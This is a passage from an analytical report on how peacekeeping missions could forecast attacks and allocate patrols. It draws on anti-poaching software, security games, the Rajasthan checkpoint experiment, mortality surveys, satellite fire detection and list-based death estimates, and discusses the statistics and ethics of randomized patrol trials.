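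The researchers tested LIZARD in a simulation based on ranger records from Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. On a scale where 0 is the result of following the old records alone and 100 is the best possible plan, LIZARD scored 57 to 80 after 200 simulated days and 71 to 93 after 500, depending on the number of places and ranger teams. An older method that also combines past records with exploration scored below zero in every test, so badly designed exploration can be worse than none. The simulated poachers did not react to patrols, which makes the problem easier than in practice.

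A mission also has far more than two places to learn about. If it ran 40 patrols a day across the DRC's roughly 940 grid cells and reserved four for exploration, visiting every cell once would take 235 days. It would have to concentrate exploration on cells where many people live and few reports come in, or assume, as LIZARD does, that similar places face similar danger. That assumption is riskier when the threat is militias rather than snares, since two valleys with the same terrain may face very different armed groups.

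### Learning from discovered incidents alone

Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, asked how police could learn to allocate officers if they saw only the crimes those officers discovered. In their main model, each officer can discover one crime, so $v$ officers in a district with $c$ crimes discover whichever number is smaller. If five officers discover three crimes, the police know that there were only three, but if the officers discover five, there may have been more.

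Elzayn and colleagues wanted to allocate police to discover as many crimes as possible while keeping the chance of discovery about the same in every district. They proved that no method can guarantee this for every possible pattern of crime unless it sends each district in turn at least one officer for every two residents, for many days. This is because two districts can look identical on ordinary days and differ only in how many crimes occur on their rare worst days. Police cannot tell such districts apart unless they send enough officers to count the crimes on those days.

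The task is much easier if daily crime counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent events with a constant average rate. The police can then use ordinary days to estimate each district's average, which determines how often bad days occur. Each day they can update these estimates from the crimes discovered so far and allocate officers as if the estimates were correct. If the calculation would leave a district with no officers, they repeat the previous day's allocation, because without officers there they could never correct a mistaken estimate.

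Elzayn and colleagues simulated this method with crime reports from 21 Philadelphia districts, which together averaged 564 incidents a day. With 500 officers, the allocation settled well before the end of the 2,000 simulated days. The estimates remained too low in every district, but the errors were consistent enough that the allocation was still close to the right one. With 400 officers, the police could meet a fairness requirement that the chance of discovering a crime differ by no more than four percentage points between districts, without discovering fewer crimes overall.

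A mission could not count on results this good. It has far fewer than 500 patrols for 564 incidents, and the simulation assumed that patrols do not change the amount of crime. Wartime attacks also cluster, and a district that is calm for months before a massacre is close to the case in which the guarantee fails. The precaution against leaving any district empty still applies, but with so few patrols a mission could follow it only by rotating them among districts.

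### Random patrols against attackers who watch

Security games are mathematical models of attackers who respond to the defender's plans, whereas the methods so far assume that forecasting attacks does not change them. The defender commits to visiting each place with a certain probability. The attacker learns these probabilities by watching and then chooses a target. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) lists several systems built on such models, including one that schedules dog patrols at Los Angeles airport and one that randomises Coast Guard patrols in Boston harbour.

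Take two villages and one patrol. A raid would kill 30 people in A or 10 in B if the village were unguarded, and nobody if the patrol were there. The armed group makes one raid and wants to kill as many people as possible. It knows the mission's habits but not where the patrol will be that day. If the patrol is in A with probability $p$, the expected number of deaths is

$$\text{raid on A: } 30(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{raid on B: } 10p$$

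The group picks the larger of the two, so the mission does best by making them equal, which happens at $p = 0.75$.

| Days the patrol spends in A | Expected deaths, raid on A | Expected deaths, raid on B | What the group chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 10 | B, 10 deaths |
| Three in four | 7.5 | 7.5 | Either, 7.5 deaths |
| Half | 15 | 5 | A, 15 deaths |

If patrols always guard the higher-risk village, the group raids the other one and 10 lives are lost per raid. The right random mix of patrols between the two villages reduces this to 7.5. An even split is worse than both, so patrols have to reflect what is at stake in each place as well as be random.

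The mission must hide which village it will guard each day, but it can reveal the three-in-four split. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) explains that when one side's loss is exactly the other's gain, committing openly to the best mix neither helps nor hurts. If lookouts see the patrol leave and the group still has time to reach the other village, it will kill 10 people on three days out of four and 30 on the fourth. That averages 15 deaths a day, which is worse than always guarding A. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) makes the same point about computer networks, where randomising helps only if the attacker cannot see the current random choice. Keeping the day's choice hidden may be the hardest condition to meet for a convoy on the only passable road.

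Random patrols also keep the mission informed about B, which gets a visit on one day in four, and they make it easier to measure what patrols achieve.

### Rangers in Uganda and Cambodia

Wildlife protection is the closest field in which people have used such methods in practice. Poachers hide wire snares and change their habits in response to patrols. University researchers worked with conservation organisations to develop the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS), which combines poaching forecasts with patrol route planning.

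A snare proves that poachers were present, but finding nothing on a short patrol is only weak evidence that they were absent. PAWS therefore trains several models, each of which keeps every record of poaching but discards empty records from places that rangers patrolled less than a certain amount. It then combines the models' forecasts.

In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) tested the forecasts in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and in Srepok. They chose areas that rangers had seldom visited and sorted them by predicted risk, but did not tell the rangers the predicted risk of each area. The table shows in how many of the patrolled one-kilometre squares rangers found signs of poaching.

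| Trial | High predicted risk | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | None |

The forecasts ranked the three groups correctly every time, but the Ugandan results are weaker than they look. Rangers there walked farther in each high-risk square, and rangers find more snares on longer walks. In the first trial, they found poaching in about 8 squares per 100 km walked in high-risk areas and about 16 in the others. That comparison slightly understates how well PAWS did, since walking a second kilometre in the same square cannot add another square to the count. The first Srepok trial is more convincing because rangers covered similar distances in all three groups.

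In the first month at Srepok, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with 200 or 300 in a normal month. This is poor evidence for the software because the sanctuary had more than twice as many rangers as in 2016, and no comparison area shows what they would have found without the forecasts. Xu and colleagues criticise an earlier PAWS test in another Ugandan park for relying on the same kind of comparison. None of the four trials measured whether poaching fell.

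The route planner in *Stay Ahead of Poachers* discourages exploration by lowering the value of a square when its forecast is uncertain, so rangers go there less. Xu and colleagues chose this because rangers want patrols that are likely to find snares, and they report that it increases detection by 30 per cent on average. But that figure comes from scoring the plans against the model's own predictions, not from field results. Over time, such a planner would collect little new data in the areas where data is already missing. The researchers point out, though, that a park could also use the map of uncertainty to decide where to collect more data.

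### Recent work on poaching

A newer forecasting model separates the question of whether poachers were present from the question of whether rangers would have noticed. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Against Poaching*, build on a method that ecologists use for animals that are hard to spot. Let $r$ be the probability that poachers are active in a square and $d$ the chance that one visit detects them if they are. After $k$ visits that find nothing, the probability becomes

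$$\frac{r(1-d)^k}{(1-r) + r(1-d)^k}$$

If $r$ is 30 per cent and $d$ is 40 per cent, two empty visits reduce the probability to 13 per cent. If $d$ is only 10 per cent, they reduce it to 26 per cent, and with no visits it stays at 30 per cent. A lack of reports is therefore evidence of safety only to the extent that somebody looked and could have detected a threat. For a mission, $d$ would be low in a village where people are afraid to talk to a patrol accompanied by the army.

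The new model scored 7 and 10 per cent higher than the best alternative on records from two Ugandan parks. The measure rewards finding poached squares with few false alarms. Kong and colleagues tested the model in parts of the parks where poaching had been heavy, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform in places that rangers rarely visit. They also trained it on at most three years of data, because older records predict current poaching poorly. Conflict data probably go out of date at least as fast.

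*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) presents a method for planning patrols when the forecast of attackers' behaviour may be wrong. The method searches for the randomised patrol plan that does best against the worst behaviour within a set distance of the forecast. This would suit a mission that has only a rough idea of what a militia will do, although the evidence so far comes from simulations and past poaching records.

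Rangers' records are also becoming easier to use. PAWS relies on SMART, software in which rangers log their patrols and what they find. SMART is merging with a similar platform, EarthRanger, according to Mongabay's *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership* (2026). But people can misuse conservation technology. Pulitzer Center's *The War on Poaching Has Gone Full Tech Dystopia* (2026) describes surveillance tools meant for poachers being used against local residents, with consequences ranging from harassment to violence. Although the article isn't about patrol planning, a detailed record of who was seen where could be used for both planning patrols and surveillance.

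The comparison between anti-poaching patrols and peacekeeping is limited. A ranger who comes a few days late may still save an animal, because a snare stays in place until someone finds it, but a patrol that reaches a village a day after a massacre can only record it. *Expand or better manage protected areas* (2025) also notes that highly mobile poachers may respond more dynamically to enforcement than people who set snares in dense forest. Many armed groups are more like the mobile poachers.

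### Rotating checkpoints in Rajasthan

The best field evidence that people learn where enforcement is comes from drink-driving checks in the Indian state of Rajasthan. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with the police there in 2010 and 2011. The police had hardly ever run such checks before. Local police chiefs named the three best roads for catching drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly assigned some stations to hold every checkpoint on the best road and others to rotate among all three on random days. A third group of stations held no checkpoints.

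Where checkpoints rotated, night-time accidents and deaths fell by 35 and 36 per cent respectively during the campaign and the 90 days after it. Fixed checkpoints had much smaller estimated effects, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two strategies was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. The study's abstract gives smaller falls for rotating checkpoints, of 17 and 25 per cent, but the main text gives those figures as the average for all stations with checkpoints.

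Drivers evidently learned to avoid fixed checkpoints, where police caught fewer drunk drivers per night the more often they checked. At rotating checkpoints, the number held steady. At the end of the campaign, the police held one checkpoint on the second-best road in every area. Even in areas where they had previously checked only the best road, they caught 32 per cent fewer drunk drivers than in areas without a campaign. Drivers who had met the police on one road seem to have assumed that the second was risky too. Banerjee and colleagues' model of driver behaviour suggests that many tried the third road instead, where they expected fewer checks.

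According to the same model, the best plan depends on what drivers already believe. For drivers with no experience of enforcement, the police should spread 20 checkpoints over 100 days and put 12 of them on the two less important roads. For drivers who know the police's habits well, a 20-day campaign with 90 per cent of the checkpoints on the main road works better. Even then, the other roads need some checks, or drivers will learn that they won't be stopped there.

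The drivers in Rajasthan seem to have learned mostly from their own encounters with checkpoints, since the researchers found no sign that news of them spread quickly. An armed group with lookouts and phones would learn much faster, which strengthens the case for unpredictable patrols. But a militia that runs out of unguarded villages may ambush the patrol instead of staying at home as a drunk driver could.

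### Testing the assumptions against armed groups

In the two-village game, the mission knows what the armed group wants. Suppose the group mainly wants to punish B and values a successful raid there three times as much as one on A. A mission that knew this could guard A on slightly more than a quarter of days and B on the rest. The group would still attack B, where the patrol would usually be waiting, and expected deaths would fall to about 2.5. But if the mission were wrong and the group wanted to kill as many people as possible, the group would attack A, and expected deaths under the same plan would be about 22.5. The three-in-four split limits expected deaths to 7.5 whatever the group wants, which is a good reason to prefer it when the group's aims are unclear.

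A security game does not correct for missing data, so that limit holds only if the mission correctly estimates how many people a raid would kill. If a raid on B would also kill 30 people, but the mission's records are too incomplete to show it, the three-in-four split allows 22.5 expected deaths, compared with 15 under an even split.

The example also assumes that a patrol stops a raid completely. If it prevents only 60 per cent of the deaths, a raid on A kills 12 people even when the patrol is always there, more than the 10 killed in a raid on an unguarded B. The group therefore keeps attacking A, so the mission should keep the patrol there. With these death tolls, mixing helps only if a patrol prevents more than two-thirds of the deaths.

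Mixing can also be a mistake when there is more than one attacker. If each village faces its own militia and neither militia can reach the other village, both raids will happen. The three-in-four split then leads to 15 expected deaths, compared with 10 from always guarding A. Random patrols are therefore better suited to a mobile group with a choice of targets than to separate local disputes. A mission often will not know whether attackers have been watching its patrols, but *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) finds that the right plan may depend on this when attackers can strike several targets at once.

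Armed groups also do not calculate probabilities as the model supposes. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) notes that the usual model suits only attackers who carry out surveillance and can observe the defender's past actions. A commander may attack out of anger or because of a rumour. PAWS learns the behaviour of imperfectly rational poachers from years of records, but a mission may have records of only a few attacks by a given militia, which may since have split or changed sides.

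Finally, in the model, the patrol can go to either village on any day. If bad roads let it reach B on only one day in ten, expected deaths fall from 10 to 9 instead of to 7.5. If the government keeps the patrol out of B altogether, and the armed group knows it, no choice of probabilities will protect the people there.

### The cost of looking

Exploration sends some patrols away from the place the mission believes is most dangerous. In the example with districts A and B, suppose that every patrol that comes across an attack stops it. If B is quiet, with attacks on only 2 per cent of visits, sending one patrol in ten there lets about 0.8 more attacks succeed every 100 days. The victims live in A, which the mission knew was dangerous, and a commander would find it hard to tell their families that the patrol was away collecting data.

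In their dual-mandate work, Xu and colleagues first planned patrols purely to gather information. The conservationists they consulted raised the same objection, that rangers could not spare patrols for this while poaching continued. Their compromise was LIZARD, in which each patrol is meant to find snares as well as gather information.

People are also harmed when a mission never explores. If the true rate in B is 20 per cent, a mission that always patrols A stops about 10 fewer attacks every 100 days than one that always patrols B. Deaths in B may never be recorded, so nobody will ask the commander to explain them. That makes exploration hard to defend inside an organisation, but those deaths matter just as much. The case for exploring a place is strong when it has many people and few reports, and weak when the mission already has good reason to think it is safe.

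A mission can also give up less protection by exploring when the known danger is lower, or by first telephoning its contacts in villages it has not visited for months. Calls will not reach places without phone coverage and will reveal little where people fear someone is listening. Visits to such places may also be dangerous, as many Darfuri refugees feared, and a patrol that asks questions once and does not return leaves the people who answered without protection.

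## Tests that would expose these failures

Exploratory and random patrols give a mission some information about neglected places, but the mission also needs to know whether its forecasts and patrols are protecting people. Comparing each forecast with the attacks that the mission later records is not enough to show this, because a system can pass that check every month and still fail badly at protecting people.

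Suppose two districts each suffer 20 robberies a month, and the mission learns of a robbery only when a patrol comes across it. Each patrol discovers one a month. If nine of the ten patrols go to district A and one goes to district B, the mission records nine robberies in A and one in B. The software then forecasts the same numbers for the next month, the mission allocates its patrols the same way, and the new records match the forecast. Nobody could tell from the forecasts and records that the two districts are equally dangerous.

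*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a forecast can be accurate because it harms people. In its hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to dying cancer patients, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. Fast-growing tumours shorten life but respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients whom radiotherapy would have helped. They die sooner, and the model then separates long from short survivors better than before. Conversely, accuracy can fall when doctors start treating high-risk patients effectively.

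Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model's probabilities match what happens both before and after doctors start using it, its use has not changed the outcomes. Likewise, if armed groups attack 30 per cent of the villages rated at 30 per cent risk, both before and after patrols start to follow the ratings, the patrols are probably preventing few attacks.

Each failure therefore needs a test designed to find it:

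| Failure | A check that would miss it | A test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The records leave out more attacks in some districts than in others | Comparing the forecast with the next year's records | Counting attacks by a method that does not rely on the mission or the news |
| Runaway feedback | Measuring accuracy on recorded attacks | Simulating the loop with known attack rates, and counting discovered and reported incidents separately |
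| Deterrence feedback | Checking that a place was quiet before its patrols left | Randomly assigning patrols among places with similar forecasts |
| Displacement | Counting attacks only where patrols go | Counting attacks in surrounding rings and in distant areas as well |
| The forecast adds nothing to existing methods | Measuring the share of all grid cells it gets right | Running it silently beside the analysts' choices |

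### Simulating the whole loop

Before a mission uses the software, the mission's analysts can test it on an artificial map where they set the true attack rates. Each simulated month, attacks happen and some enter the record. The software forecasts attacks from that record, and patrols follow the forecast. The patrols prevent some attacks, push others elsewhere and discover a few that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Because the analysts know the true rates, they can check whether the patrols end up in the right places.

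*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for simulations of this kind and applies it to bank loans, opioid prescriptions and predictive policing. The policing simulation used artificial crimes and a self-exciting model, both based on the Bogotá study of victims' reports. Each day, the model picked 50 hot spots. The researchers varied the share of crimes that police discovered in the hot spots (80 to 100 per cent) and elsewhere (20 to 50 per cent), as well as the size of the area around each hot spot where police discovered more crime. They ran the resulting 105 combinations of settings 2,304 times in total.

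The unfairness score measured how much districts differed in the number of hot spots the model picked, relative to the number they should have had. On average, it rose from 0.7 per cent at the start to 21.5 per cent at the end, so a test on the first day would have shown almost no unfairness.

In the simulation, the share of crimes discovered outside the hot spots explained 69 per cent of the variation in unfairness, and raising it by about ten percentage points cut the unfairness score by about 3.5 points. The discovery rate inside the hot spots explained only 5 per cent, and raising it made the allocation less fair. This suggests that a mission would do more good by improving reporting from villages without patrols than by patrolling more thoroughly in places it already watches.

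That ranking depends partly on which factors She and colleagues varied. In the policing case, they kept the forecasting model and the number of hot spots fixed, so the ranking cannot show whether either matters. In the other two cases, the designers' choices mattered most. The bank's rule for approving loans explained 77 per cent of the variation in the lending case, and the choice of prediction model explained 97 per cent in the opioid case. A mission should therefore vary the software's settings as well as its assumptions about the war.

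Analysts can run a small share of the possible combinations. Ten yes-or-no settings produce 1,024 combinations, but 12 well-chosen ones are enough to include every pair of values for any two settings.

A bigger gap in the policing simulation is that patrols never prevented or moved a crime. A mission would have to add both effects, for example by letting patrols prevent anywhere from none to 60 per cent of attacks, and letting anywhere from none to all of the prevented attacks move to another village. It could also start the simulation with a deliberately inaccurate record. If the analysts delete half of one district's past attacks, they can count the months until that district gets its proper share of patrols. If it never does, the mission should not use the system in that form.

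A simulation is better for showing that a system is bad than that it will work. The software may do well in simulation because the analysts assumed that militias are easier to deter than they are.

### Running the forecast silently

The next step is to run the software on real data without showing the forecasts to anyone who allocates patrols. Each week the mission stores the forecast, the analysts' list of dangerous places and a list of the cells with the most recent attacks, and later compares all three with what happened. Since no patrol follows the software, its forecasts cannot distort the record during the test.

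The comparison may take longer than expected, because only the places where the lists differ provide evidence. Suppose a mission can patrol 40 cells, and the software and the analysts agree on 30 of them. Each list then has ten cells that the other left out. If attacks occur in 20 per cent of the software's ten cells each month and in 12 per cent of the analysts' ten, six months will produce about 12 successes for the software and seven for the analysts, a gap that chance could easily produce.

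A mission can get an answer sooner by also running the software on past years, provided it uses only the data that existed on each date. It can also phone contacts in the 20 disputed cells, where an extra report is more useful than in the 30 that everybody agrees on.

Silent running still relies on the mission's records. If attacks in a remote district go unrecorded, correct predictions of them will look like false alarms. And because nobody acts on the forecasts, the test cannot show whether following them would save anyone.

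### Counting attacks without patrols

To find out what its records leave out, a mission needs a count that does not depend on where its patrols go, such as a household survey. Researchers choose places at random, visit a set number of homes in each place, list everyone who lived in each home on a certain date, and ask what has happened to them since.

*Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 households in the Gaza Strip, carried out in one week around New Year 2025. It estimates 75,200 violent deaths since 7 October 2023 (95 per cent interval 63,600 to 86,800). Gaza's health ministry had recorded 49,090, about 65 per cent of the estimate.

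Interviewers could not enter the north of the territory or Rafah, so they interviewed people who had fled those areas and asked about everyone who had lived in their household before the war. Peacekeepers' critics could use the same approach in displacement camps to learn about districts that a government has closed. The approach cannot count households in which nobody survived. It also assumes that families who fled lost as many members as families who stayed, when they may have lost more or fewer.

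Surveys can estimate total deaths well but are often too imprecise to compare areas. The Gaza survey's interval for violent deaths is 4,330 to 10,800 in Rafah and 5,510 to 11,200 in Deir al-Balah, so it cannot show which area lost more people. The problem is worse where violence causes a smaller share of deaths. *Cross-sectional survey in Central African Republic finds mortality 4-times higher* (Gang, O'Keeffe and Roberts, 2023) covered 699 households with 5,070 members and recorded 220 deaths, of which only 14 were violent. If a second survey had found seven violent deaths, that would not have shown that violence had fallen.

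A mission could get more information from a survey of the same size by asking about robbery, abduction and burned homes as well as deaths. It would also learn about the incidents that drove many refugees out of Darfur.

The results also depend on who carries out the survey and how they travel. In the Central African Republic, interviewers reached 70 of the 80 selected places. They missed seven for security reasons, six of them outside the government's control, so the survey probably left out some of the worst violence. In rural areas, teams on motorcycles were 2.6 times as likely to reach the selected spot as teams in cars. Gang and colleagues also mention reports that armed soldiers accompanied some interviewers in an earlier official survey, which would make it hard to treat the answers as neutral. Interviewers checking on a peacekeeping mission should therefore not travel with its patrols.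 The Dutch peace organisation PAX has already run independent security surveys in Iraq and South Sudan, according to its *Amplifying Voices for the Protection of Civilians*.

People with phones can send reports more often than a survey can be run. In the eastern DRC, the Voix des Kivus project gave prepaid phones to randomly chosen villages so that people there could report events by text message. NYU Abu Dhabi's *Crowdseeding in the Congo* explains that the researchers did not invite everyone to send messages because few people would have heard of the project or had a phone with credit, and some might have sent false reports to attract aid. The mission in the DRC also hands out phones, but to contacts it trusts. Choosing villages at random makes it possible to estimate what is happening in villages that have no phone.

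### Burned villages seen from space

Satellites can detect some attacks without relying on witness reports. Investigators at the Centre for Information Resilience used satellite images, NASA's fire data and social media posts to identify at least 108 villages and settlements in Sudan that fire had partly or completely destroyed between April 2023 and February 2024 (*More than 100 villages devastated by fire since start of Sudan conflict*).

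Software may make such searches much faster. *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Atwal, Pfoser and Rothbart, 2025) uses commercial images that show details about three metres across. Its model learns to reduce an image of the ground to a short list of numbers, then compares the numbers for the same spot before and after a suspected attack. A large change suggests a fire or a burn scar. The process takes about 24 to 30 hours in good conditions.

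The evidence so far comes from five incidents that investigators already knew about, and each search covered between two and six square kilometres. A grid cell 55 km on a side covers about 3,000 square kilometres. If the model gave a false alarm for one square kilometre in 1,000 each day, analysts would have about three false alarms to check per cell. Clouds also hide the ground, so the method may fail in the rainy season, when peacekeepers also lose access to remote roads. Images do not show who set a fire, and killings, abductions and looting often leave nothing to see from above.

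Satellite images of burned villages are a useful test of how complete a mission's records are. Suppose the images show 40 burned villages in districts with regular patrols and 40 in districts without. If the mission had recorded 30 of the first group and eight of the second, its records would include 75 per cent of such attacks in the patrolled districts and 20 per cent in the unpatrolled ones. A commander would then know that the records for the unpatrolled districts are far less complete, at least for arson.

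### Estimating deaths that nobody listed

When several organisations keep separate lists of victims, the overlap between them helps to show how many people are on none. HRDAG, the group behind much of the work on unrecorded killings, calls this multiple-systems estimation. HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation* explains it with two lists. List A has 10 names, list B has eight, and two names are on both. List A therefore includes two of the eight people on list B, or a quarter. If it also includes a quarter of all the dead, there must be 40. In general, with lists of $A$ and $B$ names and $M$ names in common, the estimated total is

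$$N = \frac{A \times B}{M} = \frac{10 \times 8}{2} = 40$$

The two lists contain 16 different people, so 24 of the dead are on neither. If the lists had shared six names instead of two, the estimated death toll would be only about 13.

With small lists, one missed match can change the estimate a lot. If a person appears on both lists under different spellings and nobody notices, the overlap falls from two to one and the estimate doubles to 80. A study of deaths in Yemen, *Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic*, lists missed matches as a possible source of error because many people there share names.

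The formula also assumes that everyone has the same chance of being on a given list, and that being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other. In war, both assumptions usually fail. If a human rights group gets many of its names from the local hospital, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. With three or more lists, analysts can allow for some of these links. With three lists, each victim falls into one of eight groups, such as "on the first list only" or "on all three". Analysts can count seven of these groups and fit a model to the counts to estimate the eighth, the people on no list.

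Analysts also make separate estimates for different regions or perpetrators. HRDAG did this in Peru because killings in some rural areas were less likely to appear on any list, and killings by the Shining Path rebels were less likely to appear than killings by the state. This is the opposite of the usual worry that government violence is hidden, so a mission should measure the gap in its own country instead of assuming which side's killings are undercounted more.

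The corrections can be large. HRDAG's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that investigators in Peru had documented 18,000 deaths directly, but the estimated total was about 70,000. In Casanare, Colombia, only about 40 per cent of more than 2,000 disappearances were on any list.

Such estimates assume that the people on no list resemble the people on some list closely enough for a model to count them, and list data cannot confirm this. If nobody from a closed valley could reach a clinic, a church or an aid worker, its dead have no chance of appearing on any list and the method cannot count them. The estimates also depend on the choice of model. For Gaza, Spagat and colleagues note that plausible models of the same three lists gave ranges from about 47,000 to 88,000 deaths.

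Agreement between different methods is more convincing than a narrow interval from one method. The Gaza list study estimated that the ministry's death count was 39 per cent below the true number up to June 2024. The household survey estimated that it was 35 per cent below over a longer period. The similar results are good support for both estimates, although two of the three lists in the first study came from the ministry itself.

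Missions can best use overlapping lists about once a year, to estimate how much is missing from each region's records. Comparing lists takes too long for weekly patrol plans, and attacks are harder to match across lists than deaths, which can be matched by the victim's name.

### Warning signs to track

Surveys and list comparisons are slow, so a mission also needs a few figures it can check every month. Each can show where to investigate, though none proves that the system is failing.

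The first test is to measure how concentrated the patrols are. Semsar and colleagues did this in their Baltimore simulation with the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. It is zero if every district gets the same number of patrols and approaches one if a single district gets them all. If four districts receive 1, 2, 7 and 30 patrols, it is about 0.58. A high value may be right if the danger is concentrated too, but a value that keeps rising while residents' reports stay evenly spread is a sign of runaway feedback.

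The mission should also track the share of incidents that only its patrols found. Suppose it doubles the patrols in a district from 10 to 20 a month. Discovered incidents rise from 10 to 20 while residents keep reporting 10, so the total rises from 20 to 30. A forecast would treat this as a surge. But each patrol still finds one incident and residents report no more than before, so the district is probably no more dangerous. To make this comparison, the mission has to record how it learned of each incident and count anything villagers tell a passing patrol as discovered.

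A third figure is the number of people living in places that no patrol has visited and nobody has reported from for, say, three months. On a map of recorded attacks, these places look the same as safe ones, so the map should show them in a different colour.

Deterrence feedback and displacement leave other traces. If patrols keep leaving a district and returning a month or two later after new attacks, the mission may be mistaking the patrols' deterrent effect for safety. If attacks begin in villages that have never had one soon after patrols increase a day's travel away, the attackers may have moved. Displacement may also have occurred if raids in a patrolled district give way to kidnappings on its roads.

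The mission should decide in advance how large a change will trigger a closer look, or people will explain each change away. To help set these thresholds, analysts can run the simulated loop many times with feedback switched off and count how often chance alone produces changes that large.

### Drawing lots for patrols

Only a comparison between similar places with and without extra patrols can show what the patrols achieve. Since commanders send patrols where they expect trouble, the fairest comparison comes from a lottery, though the mission doesn't have to assign every patrol this way. Suppose it has ten spare patrols. It sends six to the villages that everyone agrees are in most danger, then randomly picks four of eight other villages with nearly equal forecasts to receive the rest.

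The result then applies to villages near the cut-off. The lottery cannot show whether patrols achieve more or less in the six worst places, but decisions about where to move a patrol mostly concern villages near the cut-off.

To detect displacement, the mission also has to count attacks in a ring around each patrolled village and around each village that lost the draw. It also needs comparison areas that the armed group is unlikely to reach. The width of the ring depends on how the attackers travel. It might be 20 km for militiamen on foot, but could be 100 km or more for a group with motorcycles or trucks.

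If the villages in the lottery are close together, the rings around them cover the comparison areas. This happened in Cali, Colombia, where Blair and Weintraub randomly assigned army patrols to city blocks for seven weeks in 2019 (*Little evidence that military policing reduces crime or improves human security*, 2023). Of 1,255 blocks, 214 were supposed to get patrols and 765 more bordered one of those, which left only 275 for a clean comparison. The researchers could learn little about how any effect faded with distance. A mission would do better to include fewer villages and keep them far apart.

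Whoever runs the patrols should also avoid relying on their own records to judge the result, because patrols can reduce attacks while increasing the share that gets recorded, which hides the fall. In Cali, official records showed 69 per cent more crime on the patrolled blocks than on the comparison blocks in the weeks after the patrols ended, although this could be due to chance. But in a survey, residents of the patrolled blocks were no more likely to say they had been victims.

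### How long a trial would take

The number of attacks needed depends mainly on how much the patrols achieve. Let $r$ be the number of attacks with extra patrols divided by the number without them, so that a 20 per cent reduction means $r = 0.8$. With two groups of equal size, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level requires a total of about

$$N = \frac{7.85\,(1+r)^2}{r\,(\ln r)^2}$$

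recorded attacks. The number 7.85 comes from the significance level and the 80 per cent chance. The table assumes 20 recorded attacks a month in all the villages in the trial.

| True reduction in attacks | Recorded attacks needed | Length of trial |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74 | 4 months |
| 30% | 255 | 13 months |
| 20% | 640 | 32 months |
| 10% | 2,840 | 142 months |

These figures optimistically assume that attacks are independent. If every raid hits two villages in the same group, 640 attacks amount to 320 separate events. The trial would then need to record 1,280 attacks, which would take more than five years.

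Displacement is even harder to detect, as in the police trials. In the trial with a 20 per cent reduction, the comparison villages would have about 355 attacks and the patrolled ones about 284, a reduction of 71. If all 71 happened in the surrounding rings instead, and each group's rings would otherwise have 1,000 attacks, the trial would have only about a one in three chance of detecting the increase. The mission should therefore report the largest amount of displacement consistent with its data.

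A single mission is thus unlikely to find out within one commander's tour of duty whether a new way of allocating patrols reduces attacks by a fifth. The Security Council usually renews mandates for only a year at a time. A trial comparing software with analysts would take longer, almost 12 years, because both would send patrols to many of the same villages and the difference in attacks might well be 10 per cent or less.

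Several missions could run the same trial and combine their results. Five missions that each had 20 attacks a month in the trial villages would together record 640 attacks in a little over six months. But patrols might work against cattle raiders in one country and fail against a rebel army in another, so the average could be wrong for both. A mission could also measure something more common, such as looting or illegal roadblocks. With 100 incidents a month, it could detect a 20 per cent reduction after about six months, though less looting would not prove that patrols prevent massacres.

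Even if a mission can't measure a modest benefit, a short trial is still worth running as a safety check because it can detect serious harm. If patrols provoke reprisals and double the number of attacks, the trial can detect the increase after about 74 attacks, which takes four months.

### Whether it is right to draw lots for protection

Many people will object that a mission must not leave civilians unprotected for the sake of an experiment. This objection gets stronger as the evidence that patrols work improves. Hultman and Corsant-Colat write that research has consistently found military presence to be a key factor in how well peacekeepers reduce violence against civilians. If that is right, some people will die because their villages were not drawn for patrols.

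The usual defense of a lottery is that patrols are scarce. With ten patrols and 14 villages, four villages will go without a patrol whatever the mission does, and a lottery only changes how it chooses them. This argument is convincing when the mission has no good reason to prefer one village to another. It doesn't justify ignoring a real difference in danger, so the lottery should include only villages in nearly equal danger.

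Drawing lots between villages with nearly equal risk can still allow some extra attacks, and a mission can estimate how many. Take 27 pairs of villages where one village in each pair has a 10 per cent chance of an attack in any week and the other has a 9 per cent chance. Patrols prevent 20 per cent of attacks. Together these villages would suffer about 20 attacks a month, so the trial would take 32 months. In that time, always patrolling the more dangerous village in each pair would prevent about 75 attacks, while drawing lots would prevent about 71. The lottery would therefore prevent about four fewer attacks if the forecasts are right, and no fewer if the one-point differences are just noise. In return, the mission would learn whether its patrols work at all, which could affect far more than four attacks in later years. However, the people who suffer the four extra attacks would not benefit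 from that knowledge, and nobody would have asked for their consent.

A staggered introduction makes the lottery easier to accept, because every village eventually gets the extra protection and chance decides only the order. This works well for something the mission can extend to everyone, such as a new alert network. It is less suitable for patrols if there will never be enough for every village. The mission could instead rotate them, so that each village has some months with extra patrols and some without, though the comparison becomes less clear if a patrol's effect lasts after it leaves.

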